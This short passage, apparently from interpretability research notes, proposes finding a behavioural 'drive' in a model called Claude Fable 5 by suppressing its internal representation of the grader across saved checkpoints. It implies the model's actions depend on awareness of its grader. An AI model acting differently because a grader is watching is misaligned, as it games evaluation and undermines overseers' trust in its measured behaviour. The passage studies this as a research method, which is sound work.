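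Locating the drive is the hardest step. The representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5 would be a reasonable place to start, since suppressing it is known to change the model's behavior. Researchers with access to the saved checkpoints could suppress it in each one and see whether the same kinds of action disappear every time.
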